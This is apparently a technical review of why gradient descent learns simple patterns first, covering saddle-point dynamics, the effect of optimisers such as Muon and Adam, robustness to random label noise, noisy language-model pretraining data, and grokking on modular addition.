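Gradient descent starts from small random weights and changes them a little at a time, so a network computes many other functions before it reaches one that fits the data. A second explanation of simplicity bias is that these functions start simple and gain detail as training continues, and training often stops before the most complicated ones develop. This could hold whatever the prior over functions looks like, and both explanations could be right.

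### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how the weights change during training in a linear network with two layers of weights, where each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Multiplying the two weight matrices together gives a single layer that computes the same function, but adding the second layer changes how the network learns it.

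*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, uses living things as its example. The network receives the name of an item and has to output its properties. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark, petals). The singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits this table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it, and has a strength s that is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the table. The pattern that all four items share has a strength of 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the two finer contrasts, canary against salmon and oak against rose, have a strength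 of 1 each.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the patterns don't interfere with each other at the start. Each pattern then has its own weight w into the hidden layer and its own weight v out of it. The network reproduces the pattern at size a = wv, which should end up at s, so the squared error is (s − a)². With small steps, gradient descent gives

τ dw/dt = v(s − a) and τ dv/dt = w(s − a),

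where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one. If the two start out equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up as a increases, and stops when a reaches s. Integrating from a starting size a₀ to half the final size gives

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 3 reaches half its final size after τ ln(299)/6, or about 0.95τ, and a pattern of strength 1 after τ ln(99)/2, or about 2.30τ. At 0.95τ, the weaker pattern has reached only 6% of its final size. For the four living things, the halfway times are 1.05τ for what they all share, 1.49τ for the contrast between animals and plants, and 2.30τ for the finer contrasts. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants well before it learns to separate a canary from a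 salmon. Saxe and colleagues point out that children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

The order in which patterns are learned comes from the second layer. In a network with one layer of weights, how fast a weight changes doesn't depend on the size of any other weight, and the equation becomes τ da/dt = s − a. Strong patterns then grow faster in absolute terms, but they also have a larger final value to reach, so every pattern reaches half its final strength after about 0.7τ. The two networks can compute the same functions, but only the one with two layers learns the simple part first.

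In this model, a simple function is one of low rank, meaning that it depends on few directions in the input. A network that has learned only one pattern computes a rank-one function, which depends on a single direction, and each further pattern adds another. But the order in which the network learns these directions depends on their strengths, which come from the data. If all the patterns were equally strong, the network would learn them together.

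### Plateaus and saddle points

If the starting weights are very small, training proceeds in visible steps. With a₀ = 0.000001 and the same patterns of strength 3 and 1, the squared error starts at 3² + 1² = 10. The strong pattern is 99% complete at 3.25τ, which leaves an error of about 1, and the weak pattern doesn't reach 1% of its size until 4.61τ. Between those times the error barely moves, and somebody watching the loss might conclude that training had finished. With a₀ = 0.01 there is hardly a plateau, because the weak pattern is already 24% complete when the strong one reaches 99%.

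On a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point. The gradient is zero at a saddle, as it is at a minimum, but moving in certain directions would still lower the loss. The first saddle is the point where all weights are zero. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so neither layer's weights can change while the other's are zero.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to networks with hinge units, to convolutional networks and to attention, the operation by which Transformers combine information from different positions in a sequence. The argument has three steps. First, any point where a narrow network would stop learning also exists inside a wider one. Copying the narrow network's weights and setting those of the extra units to zero gives one such point.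 The gradient there is still zero, but the wider network could reach a lower loss, so under mild conditions the point is now a saddle.

Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical for the rest of training and are equivalent to a single unit. Training can therefore move between saddles along paths where a network with a hundred units computes only what a network with one or two units could.

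Finally, training has to stay close to such a path, and what keeps it there depends on the architecture. In linear networks, all the units grow fastest in the direction of the strongest pattern not yet learned. In a simplified form of attention, each attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel) grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its current size, so the largest head outgrows the rest and the network adds one head at a time. For example, if the sizes of two heads follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038.

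In this theory, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units. For linear networks that means low rank, and for networks with hinge units it means few kinks. For convolutional networks it means few pattern detectors, and for attention networks it means few heads.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested in simulations. As predicted, adding units to a linear network hardly changed its plateaus, while adding heads to the attention model shortened them, because with more random starting sizes the largest ones lie closer together. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

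The theory is less complete for the networks people use. Its first two steps hold for deep networks, but the analysis of the third covers only networks with two layers. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) fill part of this gap in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. They proved that when a deep network of hinge units leaves the saddle at zero along the best escape route, the strongest pattern in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other in that layer. This factor is two in the sixteenth layer, which is a real but mild tendency towards low rank.

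Networks of tanh units don't fit the theory well. When their weights are close to zero, they behave like linear networks and begin by growing in one direction, but no protected path keeps them growing that way, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect that they generally don't move from saddle to saddle. Saxe and colleagues had found that a tanh network followed the linear formula reasonably well on a hierarchical task much like the one with living things, but warned that this probably depended on the task.

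Large random starting weights also remove the plateaus, because training then begins far from any of the protected paths. Starting away from a saddle isn't enough, since a linear network that does so but starts close to such a path still goes through plateaus later. Mingard and colleagues used large weights to weaken the prior's preference for simple functions, but large weights should weaken the step-by-step path too, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. In favour of the prior, the team could use it to predict how complex the learned functions would be, while the path account provides no such number.

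### The order in nonlinear networks

The earliest direct evidence from realistic networks is in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* by Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019). They trained a network and, separately, a linear classifier on the same task, and then asked how much of the network's performance the linear classifier could explain. Their measure was

I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

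The first term is the information, in bits, that the network's answers F carry about the labels Y. The second is the information they still carry once the linear classifier's answers L are known. If the difference equals the first term, the network's answers carry no information about the labels beyond what the linear classifier's answers provide. This was very nearly true in the first epochs (passes through the training data). The network began to get examples right that the linear classifier could not explain only later in training.

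In the same year, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained networks of hinge units to reproduce a sum of sine waves and tracked how well the networks captured each wave. The networks captured the slow waves first, even when the fast waves were larger. The linear model would predict the opposite, since a larger wave is a stronger pattern. So the order of learning must depend on the units as well as on the strength of each pattern in the data. Teney and colleagues later designed activation functions that favour complex functions, which suggests that other units could give a different order.

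In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) studied the simplicity of the data rather than of the function. The simplest statistic of a class of images is its mean, the average value of each pixel. Covariances are more complex and describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Statistics that involve three or more pixels at once are more complex still, and carry much of the information about edges and shapes. The team built artificial versions of CIFAR-10 in which each class had the same mean as the real class, or the same mean and covariances, but was otherwise random noise. They trained networks on these images and tested them on real photographs. Early in training, the networks did about as well as networks trained on the photographs, but later they fell behind. Evidently, a network trained on real images uses nothing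 beyond means and covariances early in training.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones that matched the real classes only in their simplest statistics. Accuracy on the artificial images rose early in training and later fell again. They also edited real images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another, and networks early in training assigned the edited images to the second class. This is stronger evidence than a match between two accuracy curves, because the experimenters changed one property of the image and the networks' predictions changed with it.

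Language models also seem to learn simpler patterns first. Belrose and colleagues found signs that they learn the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) before those of pairs. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that Transformers trained on text stop improving on interactions among a few tokens while they are still learning interactions among many.

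These studies used different measures, and their agreement is good evidence that networks trained in the usual way tend to learn simple structure first. But they mostly describe the order without testing its cause. A linear classifier, a slow wave and an average image are all simple, but each may be easier to learn for a different reason.

### How the optimiser changes the order

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent, but hardly anyone trains large language models that way, partly because it tends to become unstable at that scale. The usual choice has been Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, so that weights with small gradients move almost as fast as the others. A newer alternative is Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon treats each weight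 matrix as a whole. It splits the update into patterns, as in the example of the living things, and sets all their strengths to about 1.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) build on a result by Vasudeva and colleagues to show how Muon changes the training of the linear network. In a simplified version of Muon, both weights of every pattern grow at the same constant speed. The size of a pattern is then t², in suitable units, until it reaches the pattern's strength, s. At time 1, the patterns of strength 3 and 1 both have size 1, so the weak pattern is fully learned and the strong one is one-third learned. The strong pattern finishes at time √3, or about 1.73. Training is fast because it never comes near a saddle, but the network also never goes through a stage where it has learned only the strong pattern. Adam is harder to analyse, though a common simplification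 of it behaves exactly the same way on a slightly simpler network.

A test with two cues shows that whether this matters depends on what the network should learn. Dragutinović and colleagues took the MNIST digits and added one bright pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could get every label right using either the digit or the pixel. To see which it used, they tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits where the pixel matched the wrong class. A small convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when the two cues disagreed, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD.

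When the experimenters made the pixel brighter, the result reversed and Muon outperformed SGD. They explain this by saying that SGD concentrates on the dominant cue, which is the pixel shortcut when the pixel is bright and otherwise the digit they wanted the network to learn. Muon learns both cues at once, which hurts when the pixel is faint and helps when it is bright. The same reversal occurred when only 90 or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

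When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit first, even though the pixel is the simpler cue at any brightness by most of the definitions in this report. Straight cuts using only ten pixel positions are enough to separate the classes. The result fits the linear theory, in which strong patterns are learned first, better than it fits the claim that gradient descent favors short descriptions.

Earlier work had mostly found that a weaker simplicity bias helps. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on two-layer networks of hinge units. The networks had to separate two classes of randomly generated points whose best boundary is curved. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, whereas Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible and made fewer errors. Adam also generalised better on several data sets with a misleading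 simple cue, once the cue no longer matched the label. The results with the faint pixel show that a weaker simplicity bias doesn't always help. They don't contradict the earlier findings, because the dominant cue in Vasudeva and colleagues' tasks was the wrong one to rely on.

A network with a weaker simplicity bias can also fail to learn structure that its tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected by a shared hidden layer. The task was always to turn one of four numbers into the corresponding vector, but each kind of input encoded the numbers differently. During training, each kind of input appeared with only two kinds of output, so the network saw 14 of the 49 possible pairs. Both SGD and the simplified Muon reduced the training loss to zero, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right answers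 on the 35 unseen pairs.

A solution that all the pairs share receives a gradient from each pair, so under SGD it grows much faster than a separate solution for any single pair. Muon removes this advantage by setting the strengths of all the patterns in an update to the same value. The hidden layer of the network trained with SGD ended up with a rank of about four, which is what the task needs, while the network trained with the simplified Muon used many more directions.

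Their last test used a small Transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. When trained with SGD, the network could count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2. It did badly on steps of −2 when trained with Muon, and also failed with Adam.

This result is fragile. SGD lost its advantage when the team replaced the squared error with the usual classification loss, when they added layer normalisation, and when they added the fully connected layers of a standard Transformer. Real language models have all three, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would behave. To test the cause, the team forced a network trained with a variant of Adam to activate its weights gradually, one head after another. It learned to count in steps of −2, although its success varied a lot with the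 learning rate. Reordering the training examples did not help Muon. This suggests that the gradual growth of the weights matters, not just the order of the examples.

Batch size may matter as well as the optimiser. A later section describes a case where training on the full data set at every step reversed the usual order.

### What happens to the simple function later

In the solvable network, the order of learning does not affect where training ends. Given enough time, the two-layer network, the one-layer network and the network trained with simplified Muon all reproduce every pattern at its full strength. If some of the weak patterns came from wrong labels, the network would learn those too, only later than the rest. The path training takes can affect the final function if training stops early, or if many functions fit the data, as with the 35 unseen pairs.

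The evidence on whether networks keep what they learn first is mixed. Kalimeris and colleagues found that the part of the network's performance that a linear classifier could explain persisted until training error reached zero, as if the network had added to its first function without replacing it. Du (2023) found a similar layering in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, though he looked only at finished networks. He attached an MNIST digit to each CIFAR-10 picture so that a 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats. The trained network used the digit to narrow down the classes and the picture to choose among them. When he combined a 1 with a picture of a dog, the network answered "cat" 99% of the time.

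However, the networks that Belrose and colleagues trained lost their early ability to classify images by simple statistics alone. A network can stop relying on a cue without losing it, as happened with the images that had an added pixel. Accuracy on digits with a misleading pixel rose early and then fell, as though the network was forgetting the digits. But when Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer, it could identify both the digit and the pixel perfectly throughout training. Accuracy fell because the pixel had gained more influence over the network's answer.

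## Random wrong labels and why the rule still comes through

If gradient descent learns strong patterns first, random wrong labels should do limited damage early in training, because thousands of examples share the rule while the errors share no pattern. Experiments from 2017 onwards mostly support this, even at very high noise levels, because the correct label can remain the most common one when nearly nine in ten labels are wrong.

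### How much noise leaves the correct label in the lead

Under symmetric noise at rate ρ, a share 1 − ρ of the images in a class keep the correct label, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels gets a share ρ/(K − 1). The correct label leads as long as

1 − ρ > ρ/(K − 1), or equivalently ρ < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

With ten classes and ρ = 0.8, only 20% of the labels are correct, but the other 80% are spread evenly over nine classes, so each wrong label has a share of about 8.9%. The correct label is more than twice as common as any wrong one.

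A more extreme case starts with one clean label and adds 100 labels drawn at random from all ten classes. About ten of those are correct by chance, so on average the correct class gets 11 of the 101 labels (10.9%) and each wrong class gets 10 (9.9%). The noise rate is 89.1%, just under the limit.

A lead of one percentage point is useless for a single image with a single label, so the network has to pool evidence over many images that it treats alike. In a group of n images, the lead grows in proportion to n, while random fluctuations grow only with √n. For the correct label to lead a given rival by three standard deviations, the group needs about 200 images at ρ = 0.8 and about 19,000 in the diluted case. The threshold therefore determines whether the labels contain the rule at all, but a network also needs enough data to find it.

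### What the errors do to the gradient

The same arithmetic applies to the gradient. For each example, the usual classification loss pushes the recorded label's score up by one minus its current probability and every other class's score down by that class's current probability. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so a correctly labeled example pushes the true class's score up by about 0.9 and each of the others down by about 0.1.

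At ρ = 0.8, the average push over many images of one class is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for the true class and 0.089 − 0.1 = −0.011 for each wrong class. The errors cancel each other out, so both pushes keep their original direction but shrink to one ninth of their clean values. In the diluted case, they shrink to 1/101 of those values.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, turned this kind of cancellation into a general hypothesis about why gradient descent generalises. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of the gradients for single examples. Suppose that a network could fit example a in two equally good ways, one of which would also help with example b, and likewise for b. The sum is then

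g = g(a only) + 2 g(shared) + g(b only),

so the weights move twice as far in the shared direction. With more examples the gap widens quickly. If 10,000 gradients of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has length 10,000. If they point in unrelated directions, it has length of about 100.

Chatterjee connects this to stability. Removing one example hardly changes a direction that thousands of others support, but it can eliminate a direction that only that example supported. Coherence, unlike uniform stability, depends on the labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* treats coherence as the property of a data set that controls how well a network generalises.

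Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST with a network of one hidden layer, shuffling the labels of 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. Every network eventually reached 100% training accuracy. The networks learned examples with correct labels faster than those with wrong ones, and more noise slowed down both. At 25 and 50%, the correct examples at first accounted for most of the fall in the loss. Once the network had fitted them, their gradients shrank and the wrongly labelled examples accounted for most of it. This shift didn't occur at 75%, probably because there were so many wrong labels that their combined contribution was larger from the start. Correct examples still contributed more per example, but Chatterjee describes the significance of this result as modest. The comparison used a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights.

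The second test is more persuasive because it interferes with the supposed cause. For each weight and each batch of 100 examples, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme single-example gradients to the level of the next ones, which mostly removes any update that only one or two examples support. When he clipped at least two values at each end, the networks largely stopped memorising, and training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were correct, which is 55% when half the labels are shuffled. With heavy clipping, though, both training and test accuracy eventually peaked and declined.

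These experiments all used small, fully connected networks and an easy data set. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes follow-up experiments by Chatterjee and others that support the hypothesis with an 18-layer network on ImageNet. It also quotes their later verdict that the connection between coherence and generalisation "is complicated". The optimiser could matter too. Muon equalises the strengths of the patterns in each update, so it should amplify any part of the errors that hasn't cancelled.

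### The peak in test accuracy and the decline after it

Researchers had observed this learning order before anyone proposed the mechanism. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks memorise real data the way they had memorised random labels in experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. They trained MLPs on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with random labels on 20 to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the wrong ones.

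To see whether the functions became more complex, the team counted how many held-out images had a differently classified point very close by. For CIFAR-10, "very close" meant a change of at most 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. A large count means decision boundaries run densely through the data. The count grew during training, and grew sharply when the network went from learning the real pattern to fitting the wrong labels.

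In another experiment, they trained 100 MLPs from different starting weights for one pass through the data and checked which of 1,000 examples each got right. On real data, many examples were right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as expected if some images fit a common pattern and others don't. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The results for real images with random labels fell in between, so the networks were still finding some shared structure.

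The decline happens because a network can only fit a wrong label by bending its decision boundary around that image, and unseen images nearby may end up on the wrong side. Early stopping, which ends training near the peak, avoids much of this but doesn't restore the accuracy of clean training. Arpit and colleagues found that peak accuracy was lower on noisier data.

Finding the peak doesn't even require clean labels. If a network is right on a share A of new images and its mistakes are unrelated to the label noise, it agrees with noisy held-out labels at a rate of

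A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ/(K − 1).

Below the threshold, this score rises with A. At ρ = 0.8 with ten classes, a network that is right 90% of the time scores 18.9% and one that is right 50% of the time scores 14.4%, so the more accurate network still scores higher even though both scores are low.

Regularisation can also help. Arpit and colleagues tested several methods at many strengths, measuring how much each hindered the fitting of random labels and how much it reduced accuracy on real ones. Dropout did best, especially when combined with training on images slightly altered to fool the network. It could cut memorisation substantially with little loss of accuracy on real data. Networks with dropout can still fit random labels, but the right amount of dropout slows them down.

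Later work hasn't overturned the rise and fall, although it depends on how the networks are trained. Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks ended up with poor clean test accuracy after training for up to 500 epochs, by default without dropout or early stopping. In at least one setting, the order is reversed. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that networks trained on the full data set at every step fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones.

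### When early stopping provably works

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) gave random labels to half of the MNIST training images, which made about 45% of all the labels wrong, and trained a network with 4.8 million weights on the full set. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted nearly all the labels, errors included. When they stopped training early, it assigned the true class to almost 100% of the training images, including the mislabelled ones.

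Their theorem shows that this must happen under the following conditions:

- The inputs form tight clusters of roughly equal size, and every cluster belongs to a single class.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least δ between any two classes.
- In each cluster, at most a share δ/8 of the labels is wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer of smooth units. Gradient descent trains only the first layer of weights, on the squared error.
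- The hidden layer is wide enough for the number of clusters, whatever the number of examples.

With high probability, the network then classifies every point in the clusters correctly after a number of steps that depends on the clusters, not on the size of the training set.

The proof splits the network's error into two parts, the distance from the true labels and the label noise. The first part lies along the few directions in which the network's outputs change fastest when the weights move, while the noise lies along the many directions in which they change slowly. This resembles the linear network, where strong patterns grow first. To check this on real images, the team examined 10,000 aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 and found only 10 to 20 directions at least a tenth as strong as the strongest.

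A tight cluster also shows where the limit on the noise comes from, because the network first learns something close to the cluster's average label. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, each by at most 2, the average moves by at most 2ρ. Rounding to the nearest class still gives the right label if this shift is less than δ/2. This would allow ρ up to δ/4, but the theorem covers only half that much noise. For two classes at −1 and 1, the guarantee holds for noise of up to 25%. For ten evenly spaced classes, it holds only up to 2.8%, far below the 90% at which the labels lose their information. The limit is this strict partly because the theorem also covers errors that aren't random, including the case where all the wrong labels point to the same class.

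The guarantee fails without these conditions. If the errors are concentrated in one cluster, its average label can be closer to a wrong class, and the network learns the wrong answer there from the start. If the clusters are loose, there is less time to stop training before the network fits the errors. Li and colleagues prove that the weights must move a distance of at least the order of δ/ε₀ to give labels that differ by δ to two inputs ε₀ apart, so fitting a mislabelled image very close to correctly labelled ones takes a larger weight change than fitting an isolated one. If training continues, a wide enough network will fit all the errors anyway.

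The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or the usual classification loss, but the team trained a 20-layer network with that loss on CIFAR-10 and stopped early. With random labels on 30% of the images, the losses on correct and wrong labels were nearly separate, so high loss would have identified most of the wrong labels. At 50%, the two sets of losses overlapped.

### Diluting clean labels a hundredfold

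In most noise experiments, each wrong label replaces a correct one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the effect of adding wrong labels from that of losing correct ones. They kept all the clean examples and added α randomly labelled ones for each, then tested the networks on clean images. The table shows the heaviest dilution on each data set. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with residual connections. For ImageNet, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's top five guesses.

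| Data set | Network | Random labels per clean label (α) | Correct label's share (%) | Each wrong label's share (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 85 |
| ImageNet | 18-layer ResNet | 5 | 16.8 | 0.08 | 70 |

These are the best results from four learning rates. Architecture made a big difference on MNIST, where a network with no hidden layers got only 40% at the same dilution.

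The design made memorisation harder than usual because the extra examples were the same images with new labels. Each MNIST image appeared about 101 times with conflicting labels, and a network can't give one image several answers. Copying each image's most frequent label wouldn't work either, because the correct class leads by one on average while the counts vary by about three. To reach 91% accuracy, the network had to combine evidence from many images. Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version with 2,500 clean labels in which the random labels were on new images, and the results were essentially identical.

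To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Accuracy dropped steeply below these numbers and improved little above them. The number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than in proportion to α.

The rough count from earlier predicts most of this growth. The correct label's lead is 1/(1 + α) of all labels, so the total number of labels needed grows roughly as (1 + α)², and the number of clean ones among them as 1 + α. Across all ten digits, this comes to about 260 clean labels at α = 10 and 990 at α = 50. The real network needed eight to ten times as many, which isn't surprising, since the count assumes that the network already treats all images of a digit alike, whereas it has to learn that from the same bad labels.

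Rolnick and colleagues explain their results by cancellation within a batch. At α = 100, a batch of 128 examples contains only one or two clean labels, so the errors cancel imperfectly. Larger batches did make the networks more robust, and noisier data called for lower learning rates. The team then simulated an infinitely large batch by training on clean labels with the loss

−ln p(true class) − (α/K) Σₖ ln p(k),

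where p(k) is the probability the network gives to class k. The second term is what the random labels contribute on average. It is smallest when all classes are equally probable, so it makes the network less confident but doesn't favour any wrong class. With this loss, accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α increased. The damage from uniform noise in that experiment therefore came from the randomness of finite batches. (The networks in the main experiments used AdaDelta, which rescales the step for each weight, so cancellation evidently doesn't need plain gradient descent.)

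### Noise that breaks the argument

Everything so far relies on the errors being spread over many classes. If a share s of them goes to one favourite wrong class, the correct label leads only while

1 − ρ > sρ, or ρ < 1/(1 + s).

With ten classes and symmetric noise, s is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. The limit drops to 67% if half the errors go to the most common wrong class, and to 50% if all of them do, regardless of the number of classes.

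Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, gradually making one wrong class more common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the correct one, then collapsed. It made little difference whether the wrong class was a digit that networks easily confuse with the correct one or a random digit, though random digits did slightly more harm.

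Their noise could depend on the class of an image but not on the image itself. This restriction matters because the correct label has to be the most common one within every group of inputs that the network treats alike, and a low average noise rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a labeller reads every seven with a crossbar as a four. Such sevens might be 1% of the data, so ρ is only 1%, but every crossed seven has the wrong label and the errors all push the weights in the same direction. Gradient descent would learn them like any other pattern. A separate section covers errors that follow a rule.

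The harm from wrong labels also depends on which images carry them. When Rolnick and colleagues put random CIFAR-10 labels on pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, accuracy fell only about half as much as when the mislabelled pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself. Random labels on images of pure static did no noticeable harm. A network can tell static from photographs, so what it learns about static need not affect its answers on photographs.

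### Random text in language-model pretraining

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so each token is the label for the text before it. Random text therefore corrupts inputs and labels together. Web data contains plenty of it, such as badly decoded pages and strings of code.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on web text in which 1, 5 or 20% of the data was random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. The difference was even smaller between models trained on the same amount of clean text, so part of the damage came from having less real text.

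This resembles the early image results, but it is an easier test. Ru and colleagues' explanation assumes that random sequences never occur in clean text, which would let a model treat gibberish as a separate case, much as the image networks could with static. The model also can't memorise the noise. The clean text had 8 billion tokens, so 5% noise means roughly 400 million random tokens at 15.6 bits each, or about 50 bits per weight. That is more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the late decline seen in overparameterised classifiers could hardly occur.

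A low loss on clean text doesn't guarantee that a model is equally useful for other tasks. Ru and colleagues also tried 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, which raised the loss less than uniform noise did. Yet when they trained linear classifiers on the model's internal features for four text-classification tasks, average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% uniform noise. The difference disappeared when they used a small MLP instead of a linear classifier, so the effect isn't very robust.

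Noise can also make a language model's training diverge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into the training text for models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and ran each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed well above its earlier minimum for 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged. With noise drawn from only five different tokens, a model with 540 million weights never diverged at 30% noise and always did at 70%. It didn't matter whether the five tokens were common or rare. Drawing the noise from a larger vocabulary made divergence less likely, which may be why Ru and colleagues, who used the full vocabulary, saw none.

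Depth increased the risk of divergence much more than width did. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs with just 5% noise. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, larger networks tolerated noise better. The divergence arose in the attention layers, where the scores that compare tokens grew too large. Normalising the vectors that go into those scores, a technique called QK-layernorm, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. So the cause seems to be numerical instability, which the cancellation argument doesn't address because it covers only the direction of the average step. Even in the runs that stayed stable, loss on clean tokens got steadily worse with more noise.

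How much the noise harms a model also depends on the model's weights when training starts. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained models briefly on artificial sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it. The models then trained on web text in which some whole sequences had been replaced by random tokens. At 15% noise, a model with a billion weights that first trained on 65 million tokens of the artificial sequences needed 49% less web text to match the final loss of a model that skipped this stage.

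The extra stage also lowered the loss on the cleaner part of a real web collection, so not all of the gain is robustness to noise. But the gain was larger on the noisier part, and in the controlled experiments it grew with the noise level. Starting with purely random tokens, or with sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples, gave almost no benefit. This suggests that the models had picked up a readiness to use longer-range structure. They came to rely less on one random token when processing another only gradually, during the noisy training itself.

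## How one network holds both the rule and the memorised errors

For some arithmetic tasks, researchers know both the rule and a set of weights that computes it exactly. They can therefore corrupt the training labels and check which parts of the trained network compute the rule and which store the errors. This is hard to do for a task like recognising frogs, because nobody can write down the rule.

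### Addition on a clock

The standard task is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, as when adding hours on a clock with p hours. For p = 97, adding 60 and 50 gives 13. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no hint that 60 lies next to 61, and picks one of 97 answers. There are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a flexible network can memorise the training pairs one by one, although a single operation gives every answer.

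Parity is modular addition with a modulus of 2, and the measures of simplicity that give conflicting results for parity do so here too. The rule has a very short description, but changing either number by one always changes the answer.

Each pair occurs only once in the table, so a wrong label can be corrected only by evidence from other pairs with the same answer. If the training set contains half the table and 35% of its labels are wrong, an answer such as 13 has about 49 training pairs, of which 32 have the correct label and 17 have labels scattered over the 96 wrong answers. The correct label is by far the most common, but the network can use this majority only if it treats the 49 pairs alike. Since the pairs have nothing in common except their sum, treating them alike already requires something close to the rule.

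### Grokking

Power and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on tables like this one and found that test accuracy could stay low long after training accuracy had reached 100%, then rise suddenly, which they called grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as the number of steps needed to generalise divided by the number needed to fit the training set, so a network that fits at step 100 and generalises at step 10,000 has a delay of 100. Long delays require scarce data, so *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the table modulo 97, or 1,882 pairs. Networks trained on larger shares generalise without the long delay.

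In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a Transformer that had grokked, and they divided its training into three phases. During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs one by one. During circuit formation, it gradually builds a mechanism that computes the sum, while the memorised answers still dominate on new pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test accuracy suddenly jumps.

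Grokking doesn't fit well with the claim that gradient descent learns simple functions first, because in grokking the network memorises before it generalises. It fits better if "simple" means low sensitivity, since modular addition is not simple by that measure. An experimenter who stopped training early, as people do with noisy image data, would stop before the network learned the rule.

### A solution in cosines

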